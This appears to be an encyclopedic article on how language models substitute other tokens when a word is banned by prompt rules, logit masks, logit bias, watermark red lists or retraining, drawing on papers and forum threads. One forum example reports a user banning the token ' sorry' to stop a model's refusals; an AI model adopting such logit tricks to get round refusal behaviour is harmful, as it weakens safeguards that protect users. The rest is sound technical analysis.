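# Substitution of alternative tokens when language models are prevented from using a word

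## Words, tokens and the points where a word can be blocked

In April 2026, the standing instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex barred its language model, GPT-5.5, from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or "other animals or creatures" unless the user's query clearly called for them. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reprinted the rule.

A language model that cannot use a word must write something else in its place. Some substitutions are harmless, as when the heroine of a story gets a different name. Others continue the habit that the ban was meant to end, as when a model that cannot write "goblin" writes "gremlin" instead. The effect of a ban depends largely on where in the writing process it acts.

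### How a model writes a word

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Common words are often single tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token, while the misspelling "develoment" is split into "de", "vel" and "oment".

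The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates them using the tokens that came earlier. These intermediate vectors, called activations, encode what the model has computed about the text so far, such as its topic and grammar. The model uses the last vector to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Google's Gemma 3 4B, the small model used in *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), has 34 layers and a vocabulary of 262,145 tokens.

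A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens existed, "goblin" with a logit of 3, "gremlin" with 2 and "bug" with 1. Softmax would give them 67%, 24% and 9%. The decoder, the program that turns probabilities into text, then picks one token, either by a random draw with these odds (sampling) or by taking the likeliest every time (greedy decoding). The chosen token joins the context, and the computation runs again for the next one.

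A language model makes three separate choices to write a three-token word, and a forced change early in a sentence alters the context for every token after it.

### Five points of intervention

The chain from prompt to text can be broken into at five points.

| Point | What the intervention changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model starts from, which now includes a rule against the word | The weights and the decoder, so every token stays available |
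| Activations | The vectors inside the model as it writes, along a chosen direction | The weights, and the set of tokens open to the decoder |
| Logits | The scores of particular tokens, just before softmax | The computation that produced those scores |
| Finished string | A word or phrase that has already appeared, which the decoder removes and writes again | The model itself, and any text without a match |
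| Weights | The stored numbers from which the model computes all activations and logits | The decoder, which applies no ban afterwards |

Two studies together cover all five points. Candussio and colleagues had models play Taboo, the party game in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. They used the same 194 Italian cards each time and applied the ban in the prompt, in the logits, in a check on each finished word, and in the activations. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared token bans, a filter on finished phrases, and retraining, using lists of up to 8,000 overused patterns.

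People write banlists in words, but a token mask works on tokens, making the banned ones impossible to choose. Paech and colleagues point out that if a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that begins with it. A filter on finished strings avoids this problem because it checks the whole word after it has been generated. A rule in the prompt has a different problem, since it usually has to put the unwanted word into the context to forbid it.

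A method that acts late in the chain can still change more than a model's choice of words. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes fixed adjustments to a model's logits, learned from its accuracy, that make 5,602 tokens less likely. Some of these, such as "Reply" and "References", are standard page text on mathematics websites. The unadjusted model tends to finish a worked solution and then continue with the web page that would have surrounded it. Suppressing these tokens keeps the model on the problem, because the unwanted behaviour happens to start with them. The paper warns that the scores are correlations, and that a suppressed token need not be a cause of wrong answers.

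### What appears instead, and how to count it

The simplest way to measure a ban's effect is to count exact matches of the word's surface form (the word exactly as written) in the output and compare that count with the count from an unrestricted model. How much this search misses depends on what replaces the word.

A blocked word can reappear through other tokens, because leading spaces, capitals and neighbouring punctuation change how a tokenizer splits it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 distinct tokens among variants of "strawberry" in GPT-4's tokenizer. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a short sentence and a copy with scrambled capitals share almost no tokens when encoded for Gemma 2. A mask that covers only one variant therefore leaves the others available. A case-insensitive search of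 the finished text works better because the variants have the same letters.

That search also misses changed spellings. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, banned words in a system that translated English into Czech. When they banned "diskusi", a form of the word for discussion, the system wrote "diskuzi", another accepted spelling of the same word. Only a list of variant spellings would catch it. Even a plain whole-word search takes some care at the level of tokens. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) searches for "the" in a model's output by decoding each candidate token with its neighbours to confirm that the word begins and ends there, but it still misses a "The" that follows another word without a space.

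More banned words get through as other inflections, at least in Czech. Jon and colleagues trained a translation system to accept a list of banned words alongside the source sentence. They translated a set of news texts once, then banned the words that did not occur in a human reference translation and translated the texts again. By exact match, 9% of the banned words still appeared. The figure rose to 34% when they reduced both the list and the output to lemmas, the dictionary forms that inflections share. A quarter of the banned words had therefore reappeared with a different ending, such as "tvrdí" (claims) for "tvrdil" (claimed). Lemma matching also misses some words. It found only 96% of the listed words in translations made without any ban, where all of them were present. The system was a small translation model of an older kind, and English has few endings, so a banned English word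 has fewer other forms in which to appear.

Italian Taboo shows the gap in a newer chat model. Candussio and colleagues told Gemma 3 4B to avoid the forbidden words and any word with the same root, then counted the two kinds of failure separately, using software that finds stems and lemmas. Of the 194 descriptions, five (2.6%) contained a forbidden word verbatim and another nine (4.6%) contained only a related form. An exact-match check would have missed most of the failures, though the counts are too small to be strong evidence.

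"Goblin" and "gremlin" are near equivalents, which have different lemmas but almost the same use. The usual way to count near equivalents is to list them in advance. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compiled 113 aliases for 17 concepts, so that "polar bear" and "arctic bear" both count as mentions of a white bear. Such a list misses any term its compiler didn't think of. It can also count legitimate uses. OpenAI's account of the Codex habit, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), classes "troll" and "pigeon" among the model's verbal tics but reports that most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

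Whether a near equivalent counts as a failure depends on why someone banned the word. One of the tasks that Jon and colleagues set was paraphrase, where a ban on "dodge" should turn "He dodged the ball" into "He avoided the ball". When the banned word is a stylistic tic, it is less clear whether a near equivalent is acceptable. Paech and colleagues report that the name "Elara" appears 85,513 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text, and their retraining method teaches a model to prefer alternatives such as "Nadia" or "Freya". Their suppression score is the percentage fall in banned patterns, so a model that replaced every "Elara" with "Freya" would get a perfect score for that name. They measure vocabulary variety separately, which would pick up some of this repetition, but an average over whole texts could easily obscure a single overused name.

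Functional substitutes serve the same purpose as the banned item but share hardly any meaning with it. The em dash is the standard example. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), it sets off a phrase more dramatically than a comma and more subtly than parentheses. A writer who can't use it may use either of those or a colon instead. Counting colons will not identify the substitutes, because most colons serve other purposes, so a person or a second model has to judge what each mark does in its sentence.

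*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) describes what may be one habit taking several forms. Twelve models wrote essays on ten topics, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The instruction removed those features completely in eleven models and almost completely in the twelfth. Em dashes persisted in most models, and in GPT-4.1 they fell only from 10.62 to 9.1 per thousand words. Freeburg argues that the dash is the last remnant of the same tendency toward structure. That may be right, but the instruction did not mention dashes, and GPT-4.1 did not use more of them once its headings had gone, so the figures fit equally well with a separate habit that the instruction did not affect. A rise in one device as the other falls would be evidence of substitution.

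A model can also recast the sentence so that it needs no substitute for the banned word. "She cut the bread with a knife" can become "She sliced the bread", a change that can't be detected with a list of words for knives. The available measures apply to the whole text. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, explicitly mentioned the concept in 10.0% of outputs under ordinary prompts and in none when instructed not to mention it. Yet on an automatic score of similarity in meaning, the restricted texts were slightly closer to the banned concept than the ordinary ones, by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). The score also reflects a text's topic more than its function. Under a ban on mentioning self-harm, outputs often turned to crisis management and safety planning, which may be what the person who set the ban wanted.

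Taboo allows a more direct test, because a reader should be able to guess the word from its description. Candussio and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B's descriptions to two judge models and checked whether the target word was among each judge's ten most likely guesses. With Gemma itself as judge, the target was among them for 24.7% of descriptions written freely and 11.3% of those written under a ban in the prompt. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the figures were 9.3% and 3.6%. The rate fell with both judges, but it depends so heavily on the judge that a single score means little without the score for unrestricted descriptions.

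Suppressing words can also garble the text. When Paech and colleagues pushed down the tokens for 8,000 patterns at once, the writing of Gemma 3 12B fell to 28 out of 100 on a quality scale scored by GPT-5, with heavy repetition, misspellings and incoherence. In the Taboo study, changing the activations caused the model to write 44.83% of the descriptions shown to human guessers wholly or partly in languages other than Italian, mostly English, French and Spanish. One description of semolina was in fluent Italian but described a hard bump on the skin. A stem check built for Italian would accept both an English translation of the forbidden word and the description of the bump. Finding such failures requires a reader, or a judge model that scores quality and relevance.

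An exact count falls in every one of these cases, just as it does when the model has lost the habit altogether. For example, a model might mention goblins ten times and gremlins twice in a thousand answers before a ban on goblins, and gremlins twelve times and goblins not at all afterward. The exact count drops to zero, but the rate of creature metaphors is unchanged. If gremlins had stayed at two, the exact count would have been the same, but creature metaphors would have fallen from twelve to two. To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter needs the count of gremlins from before the ban, on the same prompts.

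## Where the probability goes when a token is masked

If a model sometimes writes "gremlin", masking "goblin" will usually make it write "gremlin" more often, even if nothing in the decoder connects the two words. This happens because softmax shares out the masked token's probability among the remaining tokens, and anyone who knows the original probabilities can calculate the increase in advance.

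### The arithmetic of a mask

A mask sets the logit of each banned token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the banned tokens drop out of the sum in softmax, while every other term stays as it was. If the banned tokens held probability b between them, the others held 1 − b, and softmax now scales that remainder up until it adds to one. Each surviving token j goes from p(j) to

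p′(j) = p(j) / (1 − b)

Masking a token divides the probabilities of all the remaining tokens by the same number, so a token that was twice as likely as another before the ban is still twice as likely after it.

A decoder could get the same result without a mask by repeatedly drawing tokens from the original probabilities until it gets an allowed one. This takes 1/(1 − b) draws on average, where b is the total probability of the banned tokens (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*).

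Suppose a model is about to write a verb and gives "delve" half of the probability. The table compares the effect of masking "delve" with that of giving it a logit bias of −2.

| Token | No ban | Mask on "delve" | Logit bias of −2 on "delve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| dig | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| explore | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| look | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

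"Dig" and "explore" gain the most because they were already the most likely alternatives, and they were likely because they fit the same gap in the sentence. The calculation doesn't compare meanings, so the substitute isn't always a near equivalent. In one example from OpenAI's guide to logit bias, banning "pot" in a recipe may lead the model to write "saucepan". But in another, with "time" banned after "Once upon a", GPT-3.5 Turbo continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the first line of Poe's "The Raven". The fairy-tale formula has no other common ending, so the probability went to a different text that starts with the same three words.

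### Logit bias

A logit bias adds a fixed number β to a token's logit, which multiplies the token's exponential by e^β. If the token had probability b, its new probability is

b′ = b·e^β / (1 − b + b·e^β)

and every other token's probability is divided by the same denominator. A mask is the limit as β goes to minus infinity. In the table, a bias of −2 multiplies the weight of "delve" by 0.135, which takes it from 0.50 to 0.12. The same bias does much less to a token that the model is nearly sure of. A token at 0.98 falls only to 0.87, because the bias changes its odds by a fixed factor and the odds were 49 to 1 to begin with. OpenAI's interface accepts biases from −100 to 100. At −100 the factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which amounts to a mask in practice.

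*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, published by Latitude, the company that makes the text game AI Dungeon, includes figures that can be used to check the formula. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave "Paris" a probability of 41%. With a bias of −1 on "Paris", the formula predicts that its probability will fall to 20.6% and that the probabilities of all other tokens will rise by a factor of 1.35. In Latitude's output, "Paris" fell to 20.1%, and the other four tokens listed rose by factors between 1.30 and 1.37.

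"Paris" was still the most likely token, so greedy decoding still chose it. With a bias of −10, the model instead wrote "paris" in lower case, starting with the token "par", which had been second most likely at 13%. When Latitude also blocked "par", the model wrote "France is a country", which did not answer the question. The token "France" had started at about 2%, barely ahead of "The".

### When substitutes are cheap

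Banning a token does little harm when the model had other good options. Suppose instead that the banned token has a probability of 0.98 and a poor alternative has 0.004. The mask divides each remaining probability by 0.02, so the poor alternative rises fiftyfold, to 0.20. The same calculation only doubled each alternative in the "delve" example. The increase is larger here because the model had put almost no probability on the remaining tokens.

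Work on watermarking shows how often each case occurs in practice, because one kind of watermark bans tokens at every step. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a "hard red list" scheme. At each step, the decoder uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, splits the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and masks every red token. A detector using the same rule can rebuild the lists and count the red tokens, which make up about half of ordinary writing and none of the watermarked model's output.

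When a sentence could continue in many ways, some good tokens usually land in the green half and the text reads normally. The scheme fails when only one token fits. In many texts, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but it may be on the red list. Computer code has the same problem, since the first few characters of a standard loop largely determine the rest.

For this reason Kirchenbauer and colleagues also designed a soft version, which adds a constant to the green logits and leaves the red tokens available. Adding 2 to the green tokens is the same as subtracting 2 from the red ones, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. To predict how well this works, they measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each step with a quantity called spike entropy,

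S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + z·pₖ)

where z is a constant set by the size of the green list and the strength of the bias. With an even split and a bias of 2, S runs from about 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost 1, when all are equally likely. They tested these settings on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with about 500 continuations of news-like text, each around 200 tokens long. S averaged 0.807. If the green half had held exactly half of the probability at every step, the bias would have made 176 of 200 tokens green. The actual average was 159.5, against 100 expected by chance. The bias therefore changed a large share of the words, but lost part of its effect at steps where a few tokens held most of the probability. In one example the model was reproducing a local sports story that it had apparently memorised, and the printed part of its continuation was the same with the watermark as without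 it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues judged quality by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a larger model and can miss a wrong date in a fluent sentence. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, tested factual accuracy directly by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer 1,000 questions with and without the soft red list. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points when the watermark was strong enough for a detector to catch half of the watermarked texts, by 12.9 points when it caught 90%, and by 22.3 points when it caught 98%. The losses were largest for numbers and dates.

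When tokens for names, dates, numbers and other facts were exempted from the bias, and the watermark was adjusted to stay equally detectable, the loss at the 90% level fell from 12.9 points to 2.4. Most of the loss therefore came from steps where only a few tokens would have been factually correct. A banlist of stylistic words mostly avoids such steps because another word usually works, except where the banned word is part of a name, a quotation or code.

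### Masking compared with conditioning

Renormalisation preserves the ratios between tokens at a single step, but not the ratios between whole texts. The ratios between allowed texts would be preserved if a model wrote a very large number of texts without any ban and someone then discarded every text containing the word. The remaining texts would follow the model's true conditional distribution. *AdapTrack* (2025) proposes a way to approach this distribution and states the goal as a ratio: if one allowed text was three times as likely as another before the constraint, it should be three times as likely afterwards.

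Masked decoding does something else. At each step t it divides by 1 − bₜ, where bₜ is the probability of the banned tokens at that step, so a text y without the word comes out with probability

q(y) = p(y) / [(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) … (1 − b_T)]

The divisor is small for texts in which the model often gave the masked word a high probability, so masking produces too many texts that lead up to that word.

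Suppose an answer opens with "Let's" or "First", each half of the time. The next word is "delve" with probability 0.9 after "Let's" and 0.1 after "First", and "delve" can't occur anywhere else. Of 100 unrestricted answers, 50 begin with "Let's", and five of those avoid "delve". The other 50 begin with "First", and 45 of those avoid it. Among the answers without "delve", then, 10% begin with "Let's" and 90% with "First". When "delve" is masked, half of the answers still begin with "Let's", even though it usually leads to the banned word, because neither opening is banned and the mask takes effect only after the decoder has chosen one.

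If "delve" was annoying because of the kind of sentence it appeared in, conditioning would remove most of those sentences, while masking would keep them. Conditioning on the absence of "goblin" also raises the probability of every text without that word by the same factor, whether or not the text contains a near equivalent such as "gremlin".

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out how a decoder could sample from the true conditional distribution. Their constraints are grammars, sets of rules for valid output such as program code, but the result also applies to a banned word. The decoder must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would finish without breaking the constraint. Masking replaces that chance with 1 whenever it is above zero.

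To demonstrate the effect, they asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without constraints, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts any five-digit string beginning with 1, but only 00000 if the string begins with 0. Under masking, just 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The decoder often picked 0 first, since both digits were allowed and about equally likely, and then it could only write zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model with no preference among strings. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but masking produces it half the time.

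The correct weights are hard to calculate because they depend on every way the text could continue. *GrammarRL* (2026) still describes the exact calculation as generally impractical. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that the distortion at each step depends on how widely the chance of finishing without a violation varies among the allowed tokens. If all allowed tokens are equally likely to lead to the banned word later, masking gives the right odds for that step. Masking should therefore cause little distortion for a word that could turn up anywhere and a lot for one that nearly always follows a stock phrase.

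In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) simulated a toy model that writes three-letter strings from A, B and C, all equally likely. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to compare the masked output with the true conditional distribution. Banning AAA and CCC gave a divergence of 0.0155, while banning AAA and AAC gave 0.0429. The second figure is nearly three times as large because both banned strings begin with AA, so masking moved all of their probability to AAB.

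### Repairing the distortion

The simplest repair is rejection sampling, in which the model writes a whole answer without restriction and starts again if the banned word appears. The accepted answers follow the true conditional distribution exactly. Banning a single word can require few extra drafts. If "goblin" occurs in a fifth of answers, each accepted answer takes 1.25 drafts on average. The number of drafts grows quickly with longer lists of banned words and longer texts. Melcer and colleagues put it at 1/(1 − p)ᵈ for a text of d tokens, each with a chance p of breaking the rule. At one violation per hundred tokens, a 500-token answer would take about 150 drafts.

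Park and colleagues propose a method called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking. After each draft, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers the weight of the openings that led to those removals. In the binary example, a single draft of 00000 shows that almost nothing valid follows an initial 0. They prove that the method converges on the true conditional distribution, but convergence can be slow. On some of their test problems, 2,000 drafts from Mistral 7B, another open model, brought little improvement. The effect on correctness also varied. On one programming problem, ASAp returned 1,588 correct drafts out of 2,000 where masking returned 12, and on another it returned 69 where masking returned 363. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) concludes that a method that may need thousands of samples before it starts to converge is not efficient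 in practice.

Lipkin and colleagues keep the mask's probabilities and correct for them afterwards. Their decoder writes several drafts in parallel and keeps a running product of 1 − bₜ for each. Masking divides by this same product, so weighting a draft by it restores the original p(y). The decoder occasionally drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. One of their examples bans words of more than five letters. The text "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" is still allowed, but almost everything the model would write next is banned, so 1 − b falls sharply and the decoder can drop the draft.

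The method avoids checking all of the 100,000 or more tokens in a modern vocabulary by drawing tokens one at a time and removing each banned token it draws. A few extra draws give an unbiased estimate of 1 − b. With five drafts from Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised accuracy from 0.18 to 0.53 on a task that translates goals into a planning language, and from 0.78 to 0.90 on a JSON task. It made no real difference to accuracy on two of the other three tasks. All five tasks impose a format and none bans a word, so the results give little evidence of how much the correction would help with a banlist.

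Melcer and colleagues tested a constraint closer to a word ban, in which texts must avoid a given vowel. They gave 25 prompts to Mistral 7B, such as a request to describe elephants without the letter "E", and compared masking, ASAp and their own method, AprAD. When AprAD reaches a banned letter, it goes back a variable distance, most often to a recent point where the model had several good options, and continues from there. Four AI researchers rated the quality of the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one.

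| Decoding method | Quality (1–5) | Keeps to the intent of the rule (1–3) | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The unconstrained texts all contained the forbidden letter and so received the lowest score for intent. ASAp often reached its limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words, which explains its poor ratings. Only one person rated each text, and the scores for masking varied widely, so the figures are rough. Errors in the masked texts included dropped letters, Cyrillic lookalikes and invented words such as "necktube". Banning a vowel is also far more restrictive than banning one word, since it removes a large part of the vocabulary at every step.

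### What the model has already computed

A mask changes only the logits, so it leaves in place the activations that made "delve" the most likely word. At the first position where a mask blocks a token, those activations are identical to the ones in an unrestricted model. The model stores the results of its layers for each position, and later steps use them through attention, the operation by which a layer takes in information from earlier positions. The information that favoured "delve" is therefore still available when the model generates the words that follow. Directional ablation, by contrast, changes the activations themselves.

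The substitute joins the context just as a token sampled without a mask would, and it may change little of what follows. In one of the masked texts from Melcer and colleagues, Mistral 7B, told to explain how to tie a tie without the letter "I", gave a length as "two to three unches (5-7.5 cm)". The mask had blocked the spelling "inches", but the model still finished the word and converted the measurement correctly, as though it had written "inches".

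A substitute can also lead the text away from what the model would have written, as "midnight" did after "Once upon a". Ye and colleagues measured a gradual form of this drift. In their example, a model writes "session" where it would have written "meeting" and then gives the date as May 21, although the source passage has May 12. They switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact, so that only the earlier substitutions could affect it. The stronger the watermark in the preceding text, the less the model attended to the part of the passage containing the answer.

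The drift also grew over the length of an answer. With fact tokens exempt from the bias, the remaining errors became more common the later a fact appeared, and after about 70 tokens they outnumbered the errors the exemption had prevented. But Ye and colleagues altered the probabilities at nearly every step. A ban on one word forces a substitution only where the model would have used that word, so it should cause much less drift, unless the substitute changes the subject.

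## The same word or mark in another form

The likeliest substitute for a banned token is often another token that spells the same word, such as "online" for "Online".

### Why one word has several tokens

Most tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token. In GPT-3's tokenizer, " Paris" with a leading space is token 6342 and "Paris" without one is 40313, according to Latitude. Capitalization can also change the tokens. The lower-case " paris" that got past Latitude's ban has no single token, so GPT-3 produces it as two tokens, " par" and "is".

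Players of AI Dungeon can ban words from their stories, and some ban "suddenly" because it often comes just before their character's death. Latitude searches the vocabulary for every token that spells the whole banned word, with or without capitals and a leading space, and gives each one a bias of −100. For "suddenly" there are three: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The fourth combination, lower case without a space, takes more than one token, and in such cases Latitude makes the first token less likely. OpenAI's interface accepted up to 300 biases per request at the time, enough for 75 words with four tokens each.

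A list of token IDs also works for only one tokenizer, as OpenAI's guide to logit bias unintentionally shows. To block the obvious next word after the prompt "Once upon a", the guide gives a bias of −100 to two tokens, 2435 for "time" and 640 for " time". It needs both because a model continuing the prompt directly will normally use the token with the space, while a chat model starting a new reply may use the one without.

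However, the printed request goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that 2435 and 640 belong to the older GPT-3 tokenizer. In GPT-3.5's tokenizer, the two tokens are 1712 and 892. The request would therefore penalise two unrelated tokens and leave both forms of "time" available, so the guide's sample result, a line from "The Raven", probably came from an older model. The guide's recipe example also lists only one ID for "pot", although the tokenizer encodes that word differently after a space.

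### What users got when they banned a word

AI.Dev, in *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a forum thread from March 2023, tried banning different tokens for the word "red". The prompt was "Tell a joke", and the temperature was zero, so GPT-3.5 Turbo always chose the most likely token. With "red" banned, the model still wrote a joke about why the tomato turned red, because the token for the word in the middle of a sentence includes the space before it. With " red" banned instead, the tomato turned "bright-red", because "-red" is also a token. The colour changed to "bright pink" only when AI.Dev banned both " red" and "-red".

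Another user in the thread wanted to stop refusals that began "I'm sorry". With " sorry" banned, the model answered a request for someone's phone number with "I'm afraid I cannot provide you with a phone number". The user noted that the model was still refusing.

A banned word can also reappear in another language. In *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, xiao.lu had GPT-4o mini summarise a customer's request for an online chat. With "online" banned, the summary mentioned "an онлайн chat", using the Russian word. This still happened when all four English tokens for the word were banned, including capitalised forms, and the language varied from run to run. A second user got Korean, Chinese and Spanish words for "experience". Because masking some tokens doesn't change the ranking of the others, these translations were probably among the most likely tokens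 left. xiao.lu could not reproduce the effect in other GPT-4o models. When told to reply only in the language of the conversation, GPT-4o mini wrote the whole summary in Spanish.

A reply to xiao.lu describes a test in which GPT-4o got around two bans in a row. The user asked it to say "Hello World" and banned the two tokens that spell the phrase. GPT-4o wrote "hello, world!" in lower case. When the user banned those tokens too, it wrote "Hello World" in bold with extra spaces around the words. The user listed the tokens in this last version and said that none was on the banlist, but the list includes 5922, the token for " World", which the user had banned at the start. The user probably got the list by running the finished text through a tokenizer, which returns the standard split regardless of which tokens the model chose. If the ban held, GPT-4o must have built " World" from smaller pieces.

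### Unusual splits of a word

A model can usually write the same word as several different token sequences, because its vocabulary contains short fragments and single characters as well as whole words. The tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so the other splits almost never appear in training.

A language model can still read text that is split into unusual tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three small chat models the questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split at random into such tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When the researchers split the text into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models consistently wrote their answers in standard tokens, even when the question used unusual ones.

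Models rarely write a word in fragments on their own, but masking the word's standard token can make them do so much more often. If that token has a probability of 0.98, masking it multiplies the probability of every other token by 50, so a fragment that could begin the same word goes from 0.001 to 0.05. Once the model has written the fragment, it is likely to complete the word.

The effect of an unusual split on the text after it is less clear. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an unusually split word correctly 92.0% of the time. But when asked to tell such a word from a real misspelling, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, imitated the apparent misspellings and wrote near-nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear".

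Chat models avoid this because their training separates the user's message from the reply. Zheng and colleagues retrained a small Llama model with and without the markers between the two. Common English words made up 79% of its output with the markers and 7% without them. A mask puts the unusual split inside the reply, where no marker separates it from the text that follows. The split might therefore lead to further misspellings, although Zheng and colleagues tested only unusual splits in the prompt.

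Results for English don't hold in every language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the random splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its normal score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

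### How often a banned word returned in Czech

These forum examples show that evasion happens, but not how often. Jon and colleagues measured the rate in their English-to-Czech study, where 9% of the banned words appeared in the output exactly as listed and 34% appeared in some form. The model was trained on 61 million sentence pairs to avoid words on the banlist, with no mask to enforce it.

One of their examples, a sentence about the rapper Mac Miller, had eight banned words. The model still used four of them with different endings, including "text" for "texty" (lyrics), and a fifth, "diskusi", in its variant spelling, "diskuzi". It replaced only the other three with different words, such as "skutečné" for "pravé" (both meaning "real"). A search for exact matches would have counted all eight bans as successful.

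Another banned word got through because of punctuation. The banlist contained the adjective "útvarového" only as the two tokens the model normally used, "útvar" and "ového". In the new translation, the model put an opening quotation mark directly before the word and wrote it as four tokens, "ú", "t", "var" and "ového", which the list did not cover.

To catch more forms, Jon and colleagues trained a second model on lists of stems, the parts of words that stay the same when endings change.

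| Training | Exact form returned | Any form returned | Gap | BLEU with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full words | 9% | 34% | 25 points | 38.5 |
| Stems | 22% | 39% | 17 points | 36.9 |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. Both models scored 30.9 without bans. The bans raised the score because the researchers banned words absent from the reference, so avoiding them brought the translation closer to it.

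The second model, which had the stem training, was worse than the first at avoiding the banned words. The share that returned in any form rose from 34% to 39%, and the share that returned exactly as listed rose more. The gap between the two shares therefore narrowed, which is why Jon and colleagues describe the training as partly successful.

### The em dash

A punctuation mark can appear in even more tokens than a word. *squash the em-dash*, by sam-paech, provides a script that bans the em dash in a version of GPT-4o by setting the logit bias of 54 tokens to −100. Only six of them are a single dash, with or without a space. Another 24 join a dash to the word after it, as in "—and", "—which", "—not" and "—you". The rest attach a dash to a line break or another punctuation mark, or are runs of several dashes.

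Banning a mark may do little if the ban omits tokens that fuse the mark with a word. Suppose that at some point in a sentence a model assigns a probability of 40% to "—", 30% to "—not", 20% to a comma and 10% to everything else. Masking only "—" raises the probability of "—not" to 50%, so the model still writes an em dash there half of the time. Masking both tokens raises the probability of the comma to 67%.

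The list also bans the en dash (–) and the horizontal bar (―), which look much like an em dash, but it allows hyphens. This suggests that sam-paech expected the model to switch to other long dashes. However, the script prints only one sentence and doesn't count anything, and there appears to be no published count of the en dashes, hyphens, commas or colons that a model writes when its em-dash tokens are banned.

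Some models use en dashes rather than em dashes even when em dashes are not banned. *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* compared 17 models on five writing tasks, such as a LinkedIn post about a career lesson. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 17 en dashes and Llama 4 Maverick wrote 13, and neither wrote any em dashes. In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers gave 27 models five other prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote five en dashes and no em dashes. Both tests were small, and neither banned any word or mark, so the figures describe differences between models and are not evidence of substitution.

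The number of dashes a model writes without a ban may still help predict what it would write under one. DeepSeek R1 wrote 19 em dashes and 28 en dashes in the test of 17 models, so with the em dash masked it would probably use en dashes more often. Mistral Large wrote 99 em dashes and no en dashes, so it would be more likely to use a comma or a colon. The only switch from em dashes to en dashes documented in these sources was by the person who ran the 17-model test, who had given up em dashes a few months earlier to avoid sounding like a language model.

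### What a wider banlist also blocks

Adding more forms to a banlist also blocks legitimate text. Under sam-paech's list, a model can't write "pages 10–25" with the usual en dash. The problem is worse for words that have no token of their own, such as "catatonic", because banning the first token also affects other words that begin with it. Latitude accepts that its bans may block some rare but acceptable words.

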